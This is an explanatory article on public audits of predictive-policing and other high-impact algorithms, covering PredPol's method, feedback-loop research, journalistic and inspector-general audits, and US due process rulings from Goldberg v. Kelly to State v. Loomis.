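# Public audits of high-impact algorithms and the right to due process

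## What is an algorithmic audit, and why did mathematicians ask for public ones?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of decision-making software that reports whether the software meets a stated standard. Governments and companies use such software to help decide whom to police, whom to hire, whose benefits to pay and whom to investigate for fraud. An audit is public when anyone can read its findings and enough of its method to check them.

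On 15 June 2020, three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, ten authors sent a letter to the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. *Boycott collaboration with police* (Aougab, Ardila and colleagues, 2020) called on mathematicians to stop working with police departments and urged a public audit for any algorithm with "potential high impact". The *Notices* printed it that October among the letters to the editor (volume 67, number 9, page 1293). Its ten authors included Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a popular book on algorithmic bias.

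Other researchers could add their names through an online form. Portside's *Mathematicians Urge Colleagues to Boycott Police Work in Wake of Killings*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story from that June, reported that more than 1,400 had joined, and Popular Mechanics soon afterwards reported at least 1,500. The American Mathematical Society told *Nature* that it "has no official position" on mathematicians lending their expertise to law enforcement. *Let’s Take Responsibility For Our Math*, a post on the Society's blog for graduate students, backed the boycott, with a disclaimer that the views were the writer's own.

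### What the mathematicians wanted

The mathematicians objected to predictive policing, software that uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer it. They singled out PredPol, a company in Santa Cruz, California, which a mathematician had co-founded and which sold police departments daily forecasts of likely crime locations. They also objected to their own profession's involvement. In August 2016, a mathematics institute at Brown University, with National Science Foundation money and PredPol as a partner, had brought 20 to 25 researchers together for a week to work on crime data alongside the Providence police. Christopher Hoffman of the University of Washington, who co-wrote the letter, told Popular Mechanics that when a large institute does this, it is in effect saying "this is something that we, as a community, value".

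The letter argued that the software creates racist feedback loops. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026), a set of Cambridge course notes that uses the episode as a teaching case, explains that officers discover more crime where there are more officers, even if the underlying crime rate is the same, so forecasts that draw on those discoveries send officers back to the same streets. The letter also complained that mathematics makes it "too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism".

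Apart from the boycott, the mathematicians made three requests. The first was for the public audit, which they invited experts to join as a way of using mathematics to "prevent abuses of power". Second, they wanted mathematicians to work with community groups, oversight boards and organisations such as Black in AI and Data 4 Black Lives on alternatives to racist practices. Third, they asked departments with data science courses to teach the ethical, legal and social implications of these tools. Salon's *Mathematicians urge peers to stop working on racist “predictive policing” technology* lists the same requests. Due process, the legal duty to give a person a fair procedure, appears in neither outlet's account of the requests.

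The mathematicians asked for public audits because it was very hard, Hoffman said, to find out who was using the software and for what. Even accounts of the size of PredPol's business differed. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said it had about 50 customers, in a country with some 18,000 police departments. Jayadev Athreya, who also co-wrote the letter, pointed to the company's claim on its website that it protected one in 33 Americans. Both figures could be true, since some of the customers were very large departments.

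### The basic terms, in one example

In a hypothetical but typical case, a city pays part of the rent for 20,000 low-income tenants. It buys software that scores each claim for the risk of error, and officials stop payment on the 1,000 highest-scoring claims until someone has checked them.

The software is an automated decision system, meaning that its score, ranking or classification makes a decision about a person or weighs heavily in one. This is true even if an official signs the letter to the tenant. Chiodo warns that a tool for assisting decisions easily becomes a tool for making them, because people seldom challenge a computer's output, a tendency usually called automation bias. The firm that built the software is its developer, and the city, which uses it on people, is its deployer. The firm knows the code and the city knows what happens to a tenant after a high score, but neither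 may know much about what the other knows. The system is high-impact because it affects income and housing. Systems that affect liberty, work, health or education usually count as high-impact too, though the definition varies from law to law.

Before buying a system, the city might write an impact assessment, which is a forecast of the system's effects. The organisation that wants to use the system usually writes this forecast itself. An auditor examines the system and holds it to a standard, and the result can depend on which standard somebody chose before the audit began. Suppose the auditor finds errors in 300 of the 1,000 suspended claims, and in one claim in twenty across the whole caseload. The software passes if it only has to beat a random check, since it finds errors at six times the random rate, but it fails if most suspensions have to be justified, because 700 households lost their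 rent money over claims that were in order.

Publication matters for the same reason. A tenants' association can redo the calculation and dispute the standard only if the city releases the counts and how the auditor obtained them, rather than just announcing that its software passed.

### What the demand left open

The mathematicians' one-page letter is too short to set out detailed audit procedures, and Popular Mechanics and Salon each report its demand for audits in a sentence. As reported, the demand leaves nearly everything undecided. "Potential high impact" could cover a sentencing tool, a credit score or a school timetable. The demand calls for experts to take part but doesn't specify who appoints them or who pays. It also sets no standard for systems to meet and no consequence for those that fail.

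These gaps mattered immediately because PredPol could already claim to comply. MacDonald told *Nature* that his company, unlike some others, disclosed how its algorithms worked and underwent audits, and he suspected that this openness had attracted the criticism. *Nature* did not report who conducted the audits or what standard they used.

Choosing an auditor is awkward in a small field, where the people who understand a model best may have helped build it. Portside cites Andrea Bertozzi, an applied mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had co-written a 2015 study of PredPol's accuracy and invested in the company. Bertozzi thought the letter had started a good discussion and said researchers need to engage with the communities their algorithms are likely to affect.

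Setting the standard for an audit is even harder. MacDonald defended PredPol against the charge of bias by saying that it never used arrest data. He said it used only crimes reported by victims, such as burglaries, so an officer's prejudice could not affect it. An auditor with access to the input data could check which records it used. Tarik Aougab of Haverford College, who co-wrote the letter, replied that this would not be enough. He told Popular Mechanics that many people never call the police because they are terrified of what might happen when officers arrive. To test that objection, an auditor would need an estimate of unreported crime, which police records cannot supply. Aougab also objected to treating minor shoplifting or a counterfeit bill as a police matter in the first place, and more data would not resolve that objection.

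Critics of predictive policing make several different complaints. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, separates work on bias, work on whether the programs are effective, technical work on feedback loops, and community-centred criticism that draws on critical theory about race. It places the mathematicians' boycott in the last group. An auditor can fairly easily design tests for bias, effectiveness and feedback loops. The community-centred criticism is largely about who should hold power over whom, and it is not obvious how an auditor would test that.

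### The replies in the *Notices*

The October issue also carried three letters from opponents of the boycott. Ingrid Daubechies, Ezra Miller and Cynthia Rudin objected that it had no stated demands or criteria for ending it, and that it overlooked how mathematics could benefit whatever form of law enforcement the protesters wanted. They argued that if software turns out to promote racist outcomes, it is irresponsible to abandon the effort to fix it, and that mathematicians should offer their services "with increased fervor".

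Daniel Krashen, who also had a separate article on the subject, assumed that police patrols will continue. He reasoned that if mathematicians refuse to help design the algorithms that guide patrols, they give up what influence they have over the bias that police are likely to bring. He also warned against casting doubt on colleagues. Sol Garfunkel wrote the third letter. *Towards a Mathematics Beyond Police and Prisons*, the Just Mathematics Collective's response to all three, counts Garfunkel's letter as opposed to the boycott in spirit but does not quote it.

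The complaint about demands is only half right. The mathematicians did make demands, including the public audit, but they did not offer to resume work with the police once those demands were met, so the boycott still lacked criteria for ending. The audit request also partly answers the charge of walking away, because it gives mathematicians who decline to build these systems a role in examining them. Neither side seems to have addressed how an outsider could examine a police algorithm without some cooperation from the police.

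The Just Mathematics Collective, a group that formed during the protests of 2020, accepted the point about criteria but did not consider it a flaw. Its members wrote that a boycott can aim to build a norm within a profession, and that no conditions would make collaboration with the police acceptable. Some of them had helped write the original letter, but they noted that the collective's position went further and that the signers need not share it. They mainly argued that supplying the police with an algorithm entirely free of racial bias would still be an act of oppression, because in their view the role of the police is to protect an unjust economic and racial order by force. They compared this to scientists in the 1850s offering slave catchers better technology to make slave catching more humane.

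Anyone who rejects that view of the police will reject the conclusion, and the collective readily called its stance political. But whether or not one accepts that view, an audit that finds no bias does not answer the objection that a system's owner should not have the power the system serves.

### Can an audit settle whether a system should exist?

Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel (2021) make a narrower, mathematical criticism in *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing*. They read twenty papers on the theory of crime hotspots, which underlies much predictive policing. Most of the papers contain no crime data, and therefore no biased records. The two mathematicians objected to the problem that the equations solve, not to the equations themselves.

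They took one paper as representative. In its model, each place x has an attractiveness to crime, A, and a density of potential offenders, ρ, and the product ρA gives the amount of crime there. The planner chooses κ, the number of officers at each place. A deterrence factor d(κ) then scales the crime down: it equals 1 where police make no difference and approaches 0 as officers accumulate. The task is to

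minimise ∫ d(κ) ρ A dx, subject to ∫ κ dx = K,

where K is the total number of officers available.

In this model, police only deter crime. The quantity the planner minimises leaves out the harm a stop can do, such as humiliating an innocent person, injury or death. The number of officers, K, is also an input, so the solution shows where to send them but not whether the city should hire fewer and spend the money on housing. An auditor could confirm that a deployment plan was the exact optimum for this problem without learning anything about the harm police do or how many officers the city should have. Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel suggest that distributing housing, food and health care would be a better optimisation problem.

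An auditor could count the harms too, and probably should, but someone must first decide how many wrongful stops a prevented burglary is worth. A system that fails at the job its deployer bought it for loses the main argument for keeping it, but passing an audit shows only that a system meets a standard, and leaves open whether that job should be done with software, or at all. Athreya's position is consistent with this. He told Popular Mechanics that predictive policing should never exist, but he had already signed a demand for audits, which would at least apply to any systems that stayed in use.

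Some members of Congress later asked for due process as well as audits. In April 2021, six senators and two representatives, all Democrats, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about predictive policing. Their main request, quoted in Nextgov's *Democrats Question Justice Department on Use of Predictive Policing Algorithms*, was that the Justice Department help ensure that any such algorithms in use are fully documented, face "ongoing, independent audits by experts", and come with "a system of due process for those impacted". If the department could not ensure this, they wanted it to stop funding the tools. They also asked for the name of every jurisdiction that had run predictive policing software with the department's money, and for yearly spending figures for 2010 to 2020.

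This fills some of the gaps in the mathematicians' sentence by calling for independent expert auditors, audits that continue for as long as the system runs, and financial penalties for failure. The passage that Nextgov quotes still sets no standard and does not require anyone to publish the results. Its main addition is due process, which chiefly means notice, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker. In the rent example, an auditor's count of 700 unjustified suspensions would not restore anyone's rent. A hearing can restore one tenant's rent, but the city may never learn about the other 699 suspensions unless somebody collects the results of many hearings.

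## What have audits of predictive policing found?

Academics, journalists and a police inspector general have examined PredPol, the software that the mathematicians singled out in 2020. They learned a lot about where it sent officers, less about whether its forecasts came true, and very little about whether it reduced crime.

### How PredPol chose where to send officers

A police department set up an automatic feed of its crime reports and chose which crimes it wanted PredPol to forecast. The algorithm used the type, place and time of each past crime. For every shift, it marked boxes of about 500 by 500 feet on a map, and the company advised officers to spend any free time during the shift inside them.

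The method comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast crime rate in area r at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where the sum runs over past crimes in that area, at times t_i. The background rate μ_r is the area's usual level of crime, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime sets off on average, and ω is the speed at which that effect fades. Suppose an area has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2. One day after a burglary, the forecast is 0.049 higher, so it has nearly doubled. Ten days after, the burglary adds only 0.008. Officers go to the areas with the highest totals.

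The formula does not use race or income, and PredPol said that this "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations. But the t_i are the times of recorded incidents. Ensign and colleagues point out that the software therefore forecasts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where crime will happen.

### The feedback loop

Police records include incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. The feedback loop that the mathematicians warned of arises from the incidents officers discover, because officers can discover them only where they patrol.

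Ensign and colleagues modelled this with an urn. It holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but the records start with six crimes in A and four in B. On average, the officer visits A on 60 percent of days and so finds 60 percent of new crimes there. More patrolling doesn't correct the error. In a single run, A's share can drift away from 60 percent, but where it settles depends on the starting records and luck, not on the crime rates.

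Now suppose that a visit turns up a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. If patrols matched crime, B would get 52.4 percent of them. In the urn, B's share approaches 100 percent with probability 1. B starts with 40 percent of the balls but gains about 42 percent of the new ones, so its share rises slowly and continues past 52.4 percent.

Here the loop erases A's false lead and then sends B more than its share of patrols, so it doesn't always preserve an old prejudice. The shift can also take a very long time. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, the districts draw level after about 700 recorded crimes, but B needs trillions to reach 90 percent of patrols. A wider gap in crime rates speeds this up, as does discarding old records, which PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day,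 and removed each ball with a probability of 1 percent a day. Over 1,000 days, the district with more incidents went from a majority of patrols to practically all of them, although it had only 56.7 percent of the crime.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in no matter where officers are. If reports and discoveries count equally in the 10 and 11 percent example, and residents report crime at its true rate, B gets 53.6 percent of patrols under the researchers' formula instead of 52.4. The error is small but grows with the gap between districts.

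They also proposed that the police discard some of the crimes that officers discover before feeding the rest to the software. If officers visit a district 90 percent of the time, the police would discard 90 percent of the crimes that officers discover there. In simulations, this brought the forecasts back to roughly the right proportions. Nobody has to inspect the code to do this, but the police do need records that separate discovered crimes from reported ones.

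### The Oakland simulation and PredPol's defence

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because a national health survey measured drug use independently of the police. Combining the survey with census data, they estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. In the police records, drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

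The algorithm followed the records, so it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20 percent wherever they went. When those extra crimes were added to the data, the algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already picked. Because the 20 percent was an assumption and Oakland wasn't using PredPol, this was a demonstration of what the algorithm could do with skewed records, not an audit of a system in use.

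PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not forecast drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study used drug crime because it was the crime for which an independent measure existed, and that the argument applied to any unrepresentative police records. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), however, identified four police agencies that had used PredPol to forecast drug crimes. MacDonald said that the company advised against it but that agencies made their own decisions.

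The company's broader defence, that it relied on victims' reports, partly answers the concern about a feedback loop. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make around 80 percent of crime reports and police at the scene about 6 percent. But experts and police told The Markup that the feed also included incidents reported by officers, so the defence wasn't strictly true.

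Victims' reports are also a biased measure of crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that victims reported only 40 percent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Akpinar and colleagues, who simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's own rates of victimisation and reporting. Districts where victims were less likely to go to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true level of crime. The simulation did not feed data from patrols back into the predictions, so the distortion came from reporting alone.

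The direction of this bias is less clear in American cities. Tarik Aougab objected that many people are too frightened to call the police, which would hide crime in heavily policed neighbourhoods and send patrols elsewhere. But in the Bureau's national surveys, white and wealthier victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black, Latino and poorer victims, which would skew forecasts towards poor and minority areas. Both patterns could occur in different places, and an auditor can't tell from a national average which applies to a particular city.

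### Where the software sent officers

The largest audit was possible because a page on the Los Angeles Police Department's website linked to an unprotected server holding millions of PredPol forecasts for dozens of police forces. Reporters from the news outlets Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded them and kept 5.9 million forecasts for 38 American police agencies. They ranked each jurisdiction's census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents, by number of forecasts, and compared the residents of the top and bottom 5 percent with those of the whole jurisdiction (The Markup, 2021).

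In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. In at least 28, the least-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of white residents. In at least 27, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of low-income households. The relationship was weaker across all block groups, where the median correlation with the number of forecasts was 0.16 for the proportion of Black residents and −0.26 for the proportion of white residents. The pattern did not hold in about ten jurisdictions, partly because many forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks in wealthier areas.

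MacDonald called the data incomplete and erroneous, mainly because it included test forecasts made after contracts had ended. The reporters had already removed those forecasts. He also said that if some areas got more patrol boxes, it was because people there reported more crime.

Both sides therefore accept the distribution but disagree about what it means. The leaked forecasts can show who lived in the boxes, but not whether the boxes were out of proportion to crime, or whether police would have patrolled differently without the software. PredPol's founders had looked into both questions. In a 2018 paper, they calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly between the groups but was less accurate. The company declined to adopt it, saying it would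 reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

The founders also used a field trial in Los Angeles to compare arrests on days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas with arrests on days when police analysts chose them. The share of arrests involving minority residents did not differ significantly. This is decent evidence that the software did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts did during the trial. But the comparison would also show no difference if the software and the analysts were equally skewed, and it did not follow the effects of feedback over years.

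Semsar and colleagues tried to fill that gap for Baltimore by simulating 300 days of patrols under PredPol's method and under ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends officers where recorded crime has been densest. PredPol's method caught the largest share of crimes in seven of eight settings and divided officers most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five. Both methods produced feedback loops, and they warn that PredPol's amplified bias faster. In some settings patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, so an auditor can't assume that Oakland's result holds elsewhere. The simulation also treats the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it can't detect bias in those records.

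### Whether the forecasts came true

These forecasts are hard to check. If officers visit a box and no crime occurs, either the forecast was wrong or the officers deterred the crime. An auditor needs to know which boxes officers visited. Of the 38 agencies, only Plainfield, New Jersey, gave reporters more than a couple of days of that data.

Plainfield was an ideal test because its police had bought the software but hardly used it. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes 23,760 forecasts from February to December 2018. Officers had visited the locations of 129 of them, which the department said was a coincidence. The analysis excluded these and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports, counting a forecast as correct when the type of crime, place and shift all matched a report.

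| Crime | Forecasts without a patrol | Successful forecasts | Reported crimes | Crimes that a forecast matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 |
| Burglary | about 10,100 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 |

Even a perfect system could not have had a much higher success rate. With 139 robberies and assaults and 5,722 forecasts, matching every crime to one forecast would give a rate of only 2.4 percent. The last two columns are more informative. They show that the software predicted about one in seven robberies and assaults and one in fourteen burglaries, while issuing around 80 forecasts a day in a city of 54,000 people. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not compare the software with a more useful baseline, such as a map of last year's crimes.

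Mohler and colleagues (2015), who included PredPol's founders and one of its investors, the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi, compared the company's algorithm with crime analysts. They ran a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police areas and compared forecasts in two districts of Kent, England. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2019), in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, reports that they found crime almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm picked as in those the analysts picked.

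The two findings are compatible, because software can outperform an analyst and still be wrong about nearly every box. They differ more in how far an outsider can check them. The Plainfield reporters had no stake in the product, and The Markup published its code and data so anyone could rerun the analysis. The Plainfield analysis is therefore a public audit in the full sense, although it covers one small city for ten months.

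### Whether the patrols reduced crime

The founders' trial is also the best evidence on this question. Patrols in the algorithm's boxes cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, about twice the reduction from patrols in the analysts' boxes. The founders stood to gain from that result, so an independent check would have been useful.

In August 2018, the civilian commission that oversees the Los Angeles police department asked for a review of the department's data-driven programmes. The inspector general attempted the audit with access that outsiders lacked, including to the logs of patrol time. According to the department's main dashboard, officers spent 41 percent more time in PredPol boxes in 2018 than in 2017, and vehicle crime, the only kind Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast, fell by 3 percent.

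Then the inspector general compared the dashboard with PredPol's own records. For Devonshire, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours and PredPol's records showed 901. For Harbor, the dashboard showed 9 hours and PredPol's records showed 373. One system relied on officers typing a code when they entered and left a box, and the other tracked their cars by satellite. The inspector general stopped the analysis because the figures could not be reconciled, and drew no conclusion about whether PredPol reduced crime.

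The review found that officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes in January 2019. About 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, probably because officers were just driving through. The most-visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The inspector general recommended keeping police buildings out of the boxes, reconciling the data, publishing regular figures and seeking independent evaluations.

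Even with clean logs, an auditor might not have been able to tell whether the patrols affected crime. Crime rises and falls for many reasons, and the department had no comparison group once PredPol was available everywhere. To measure the patrols' effect, the department would have had to keep assigning boxes at random, as the trial did, or introduce the software in stages, neither of which an auditor can do after the rollout.

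### What none of the audits could establish

All of these studies measured crime through records or estimates. The crime reports in Plainfield did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident, so nobody could apply Ensign and colleagues' repair or test for a feedback loop there. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a way to audit the records themselves by comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. This method can flag an area whose profile looks unusual, but the paper warns that it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

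No one could trace the software's effect on a particular person, either. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) recounts that reporters asked the other 37 agencies whether any arrest had resulted directly from a forecast, and none could name one. The forecasts may have changed little, or nobody may have kept track. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the reporters that prosecutors do not disclose when software recommended a patrol, and the prosecutors' association suggested that prosecutors don't know when it did.

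### Predictive policing after PredPol

According to The Markup's data, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. When reporters contacted the 38 agencies in 2021, 13 replied, and 11 of those had stopped using the software. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they already knew the information it provided, and the chief in Piscataway, New Jersey, called it useless. The company, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger police technology firm formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to a patrol product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought PredPol's crime-prediction code.

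The published audits therefore describe a product that is no longer sold, and their results don't carry over to its replacement. Police interest in such tools has continued after PredPol. Semsar and colleagues write in 2026 that Baltimore, which took up predictive policing around 2018, now uses more AI in law enforcement than before. They also write that its police adopted predictive tools without first evaluating how they would work in the city.

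## What does due process require when software decides?

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the U.S. Constitution require governments to follow due process when they take a person's life, liberty or property. This requirement covers little of predictive policing, because marking an area on a patrol map does not take any of these from the people who live there. Officials do take liberty or property when they rely on a score to stop a benefit, end a job or send someone to prison, and most of the law on software and fair procedure comes from such disputes.

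### Notice and a hearing before payments stop

The leading case, which predates the software, began in the late 1960s, when twenty New Yorkers on welfare sued officials who had ended their payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. The city responded with a new procedure. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. The recipient then received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped.

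In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority accepted seven days' notice by letter but objected that recipients could not speak to the official who decided or question the witnesses against them. The majority held that recipients must get a hearing before payments stop, because people on welfare have nothing else to live on while they wait. At the hearing, they must be able to give evidence in person, cross-examine witnesses and bring a lawyer if they have one. The official who decides must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, give reasons, and have played no part in the original decision.

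The majority also repeated an older principle that if the government's case against a person depends on facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can try to show that the evidence is untrue. In the earlier example of a city that suspends 1,000 tenants' rent payments because of their risk scores, a letter that gave only a high score would probably fail this requirement, because the tenant would have no fact to dispute.

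Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the ruling would leave the government paying people money that it did not owe them and that they could never repay. He also complained that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another, with "nothing that indicates what tomorrow's balance will be".

### How judges weigh a safeguard

Six years later the balance came out the other way. A state agency had decided that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and the federal government stopped his benefits without a prior hearing. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the majority set out three factors that judges still use to decide how much procedure a person is due:

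1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The majority reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and that doctors' written reports usually settle whether a claimant is disabled. Eldridge's representative could see the whole file and answer it in writing. The majority held that this was enough, although a claimant could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

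A hypothetical example shows how the factors work together. Suppose an agency uses software to end 10,000 people's benefits a year, and 8 percent of the terminations are wrong. Each mistake costs a household $6,000. An official could review every termination before it takes effect, at $200 a case, and would catch three quarters of the mistakes.

Cost of review: 10,000 × $200 = $2 million

Losses avoided: 10,000 × 0.08 × 0.75 × $6,000 = $3.6 million

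On these figures, the review is worth its cost. It would no longer be worth it if fewer than 4.4 percent of terminations were wrong, or if reviewers caught fewer than 42 percent of the mistakes.

Courts weigh a person's loss, the risk of error, and the government's costs by judgment rather than calculation. A $6,000 loss can mean eviction for one family and smaller savings for another, and no formula can compare either harm with the cost of an official's time. In *Mathews*, the two sides offered error rates ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 percent. The high figure was the share of appealed decisions that claimants overturned at a late stage. The low figure was a share of all terminations and excluded mistakes the agency corrected early. The Supreme Court called both error rates and cost relevant but not controlling, and gave substantial weight to the administrators' good-faith judgment.

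The majority in *Mathews* wanted to know the risk of error across cases in general, not in the rare exception. An auditor could estimate that risk from a random sample of benefit terminations, and a claimant usually lacks such an estimate.

### When the rule is in the code

American law distinguishes official decisions about particular people from rules that apply to many. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city charged particular landowners for paving the street beside their property. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing because the charge depended on facts about each of them. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver, and the Court held that no individual owner had a right to a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people,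 they cannot all have a direct voice in it. They can vote, and Congress later added notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must respond to what the public says about it.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated systems both make rules and decide individual cases, without the safeguards that apply to either. Programmers who turned Colorado's benefit rules into code changed more than 900 of them. The software applied the new versions to everyone, though nobody had voted on them or had a chance to comment.

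Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal food stamp rules count people as homeless during temporary stays of up to 90 days in someone else's home, and homeless people can qualify for larger payments. A caseworker enters the woman's details, including an answer to the software's question about whether she is a "beggar", and the software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misdescribed her stay with her sister, which is the sort of mistake hearings are meant to correct. Or the programmers may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives, which would be a new rule made without public comment. The beggar question, which no federal or state policy called for, could also have caused the decision. Because the system keeps no record of its steps, she cannot tell which of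 these happened, and therefore which procedure she is entitled to.

A hearing may not help much either, because hearing officers are prone to automation bias too. The legal test of impartiality does not address this bias, since it mainly disqualifies people with a personal or financial stake in the case. Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and she wanted hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the software.

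Citron's most original argument is that judges who apply the *Mathews* factors to a single claimant count the whole cost of examining software but only a small fraction of the benefit. Suppose that in the invented example an expert would charge $300,000 to examine the code. A judge who compared that with one household's $6,000 would refuse to order the examination. But if the expert traced half of the year's 800 mistakes to one faulty rule, correcting it would save households $2.4 million in the first year and keep preventing mistakes in later years at almost no cost. Hearings, by contrast, must be paid for each time, which is partly why the Supreme Court declined to require full hearings for suspended school students in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975).

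Citron argues that any agency that installs a large computer system can expect errors in it and can provide for them in advance. An opponent could reply that a programming error is an accident, for which compensation afterwards is enough. The Supreme Court took roughly that view of accidents in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), when prison staff lost an inmate's package. Citron distinguishes that case because nobody can foresee which guard will lose which parcel. This distinction seems right, at least for an agency that has not tested its software.

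To replace the missing public comment, Citron proposed publishing the source code, letting the public help design systems, and testing them before launch and after every policy change. The tests would use hypothetical cases, written by independent experts, with known correct answers. Such testing is close to an algorithmic audit and is probably the most practical of the proposals. Publishing the code is less useful than it seems, because a systems analyst told Citron that Colorado's would have been slow and expensive to decipher even if it were public. Citron also accepts that agencies can't consult the public on every choice a programmer makes, and would reserve consultation for choices that amount to new rules, though people will disagree about which those are.

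The proposals suit software that applies legal rules better than software that predicts what people will do. An expert can work out whether the woman in Colorado is legally homeless and compare the answer with the system's. But nobody can know in advance whether a particular defendant will commit another crime, so a test case for that prediction has no correct answer to compare against. An auditor can still measure how often such a system is right across many people.

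### Two rulings on secret scores

In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge mentioned Loomis's high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer treated the scoring method as a trade secret. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, stresses that neither the court nor Loomis ever saw the method.

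In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that sentencing him with the help of a risk score calculated by a secret method violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It noted that he could check his questionnaire answers and the details from his criminal record, and that the judge had given independent reasons for the sentence. It held that such a score, used properly, does not violate due process.

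*SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2016) lists the conditions, which look strict. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must also carry a written warning that the method is secret, that no validation study has been done for Wisconsin's population, and that there are concerns that such tools misclassify minority offenders.

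These conditions are hard to enforce. A judge may consider the score when assessing whether a person can live safely in the community but may not let it determine whether that person goes to prison, and at sentencing those are often the same question. A judge who has seen the score can nearly always list other factors that support the same conclusion. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much, and a judge could learn that only from evidence about the tool's accuracy. A defendant who can check only the inputs can correct a miscounted arrest but cannot argue that the tool gives arrests too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

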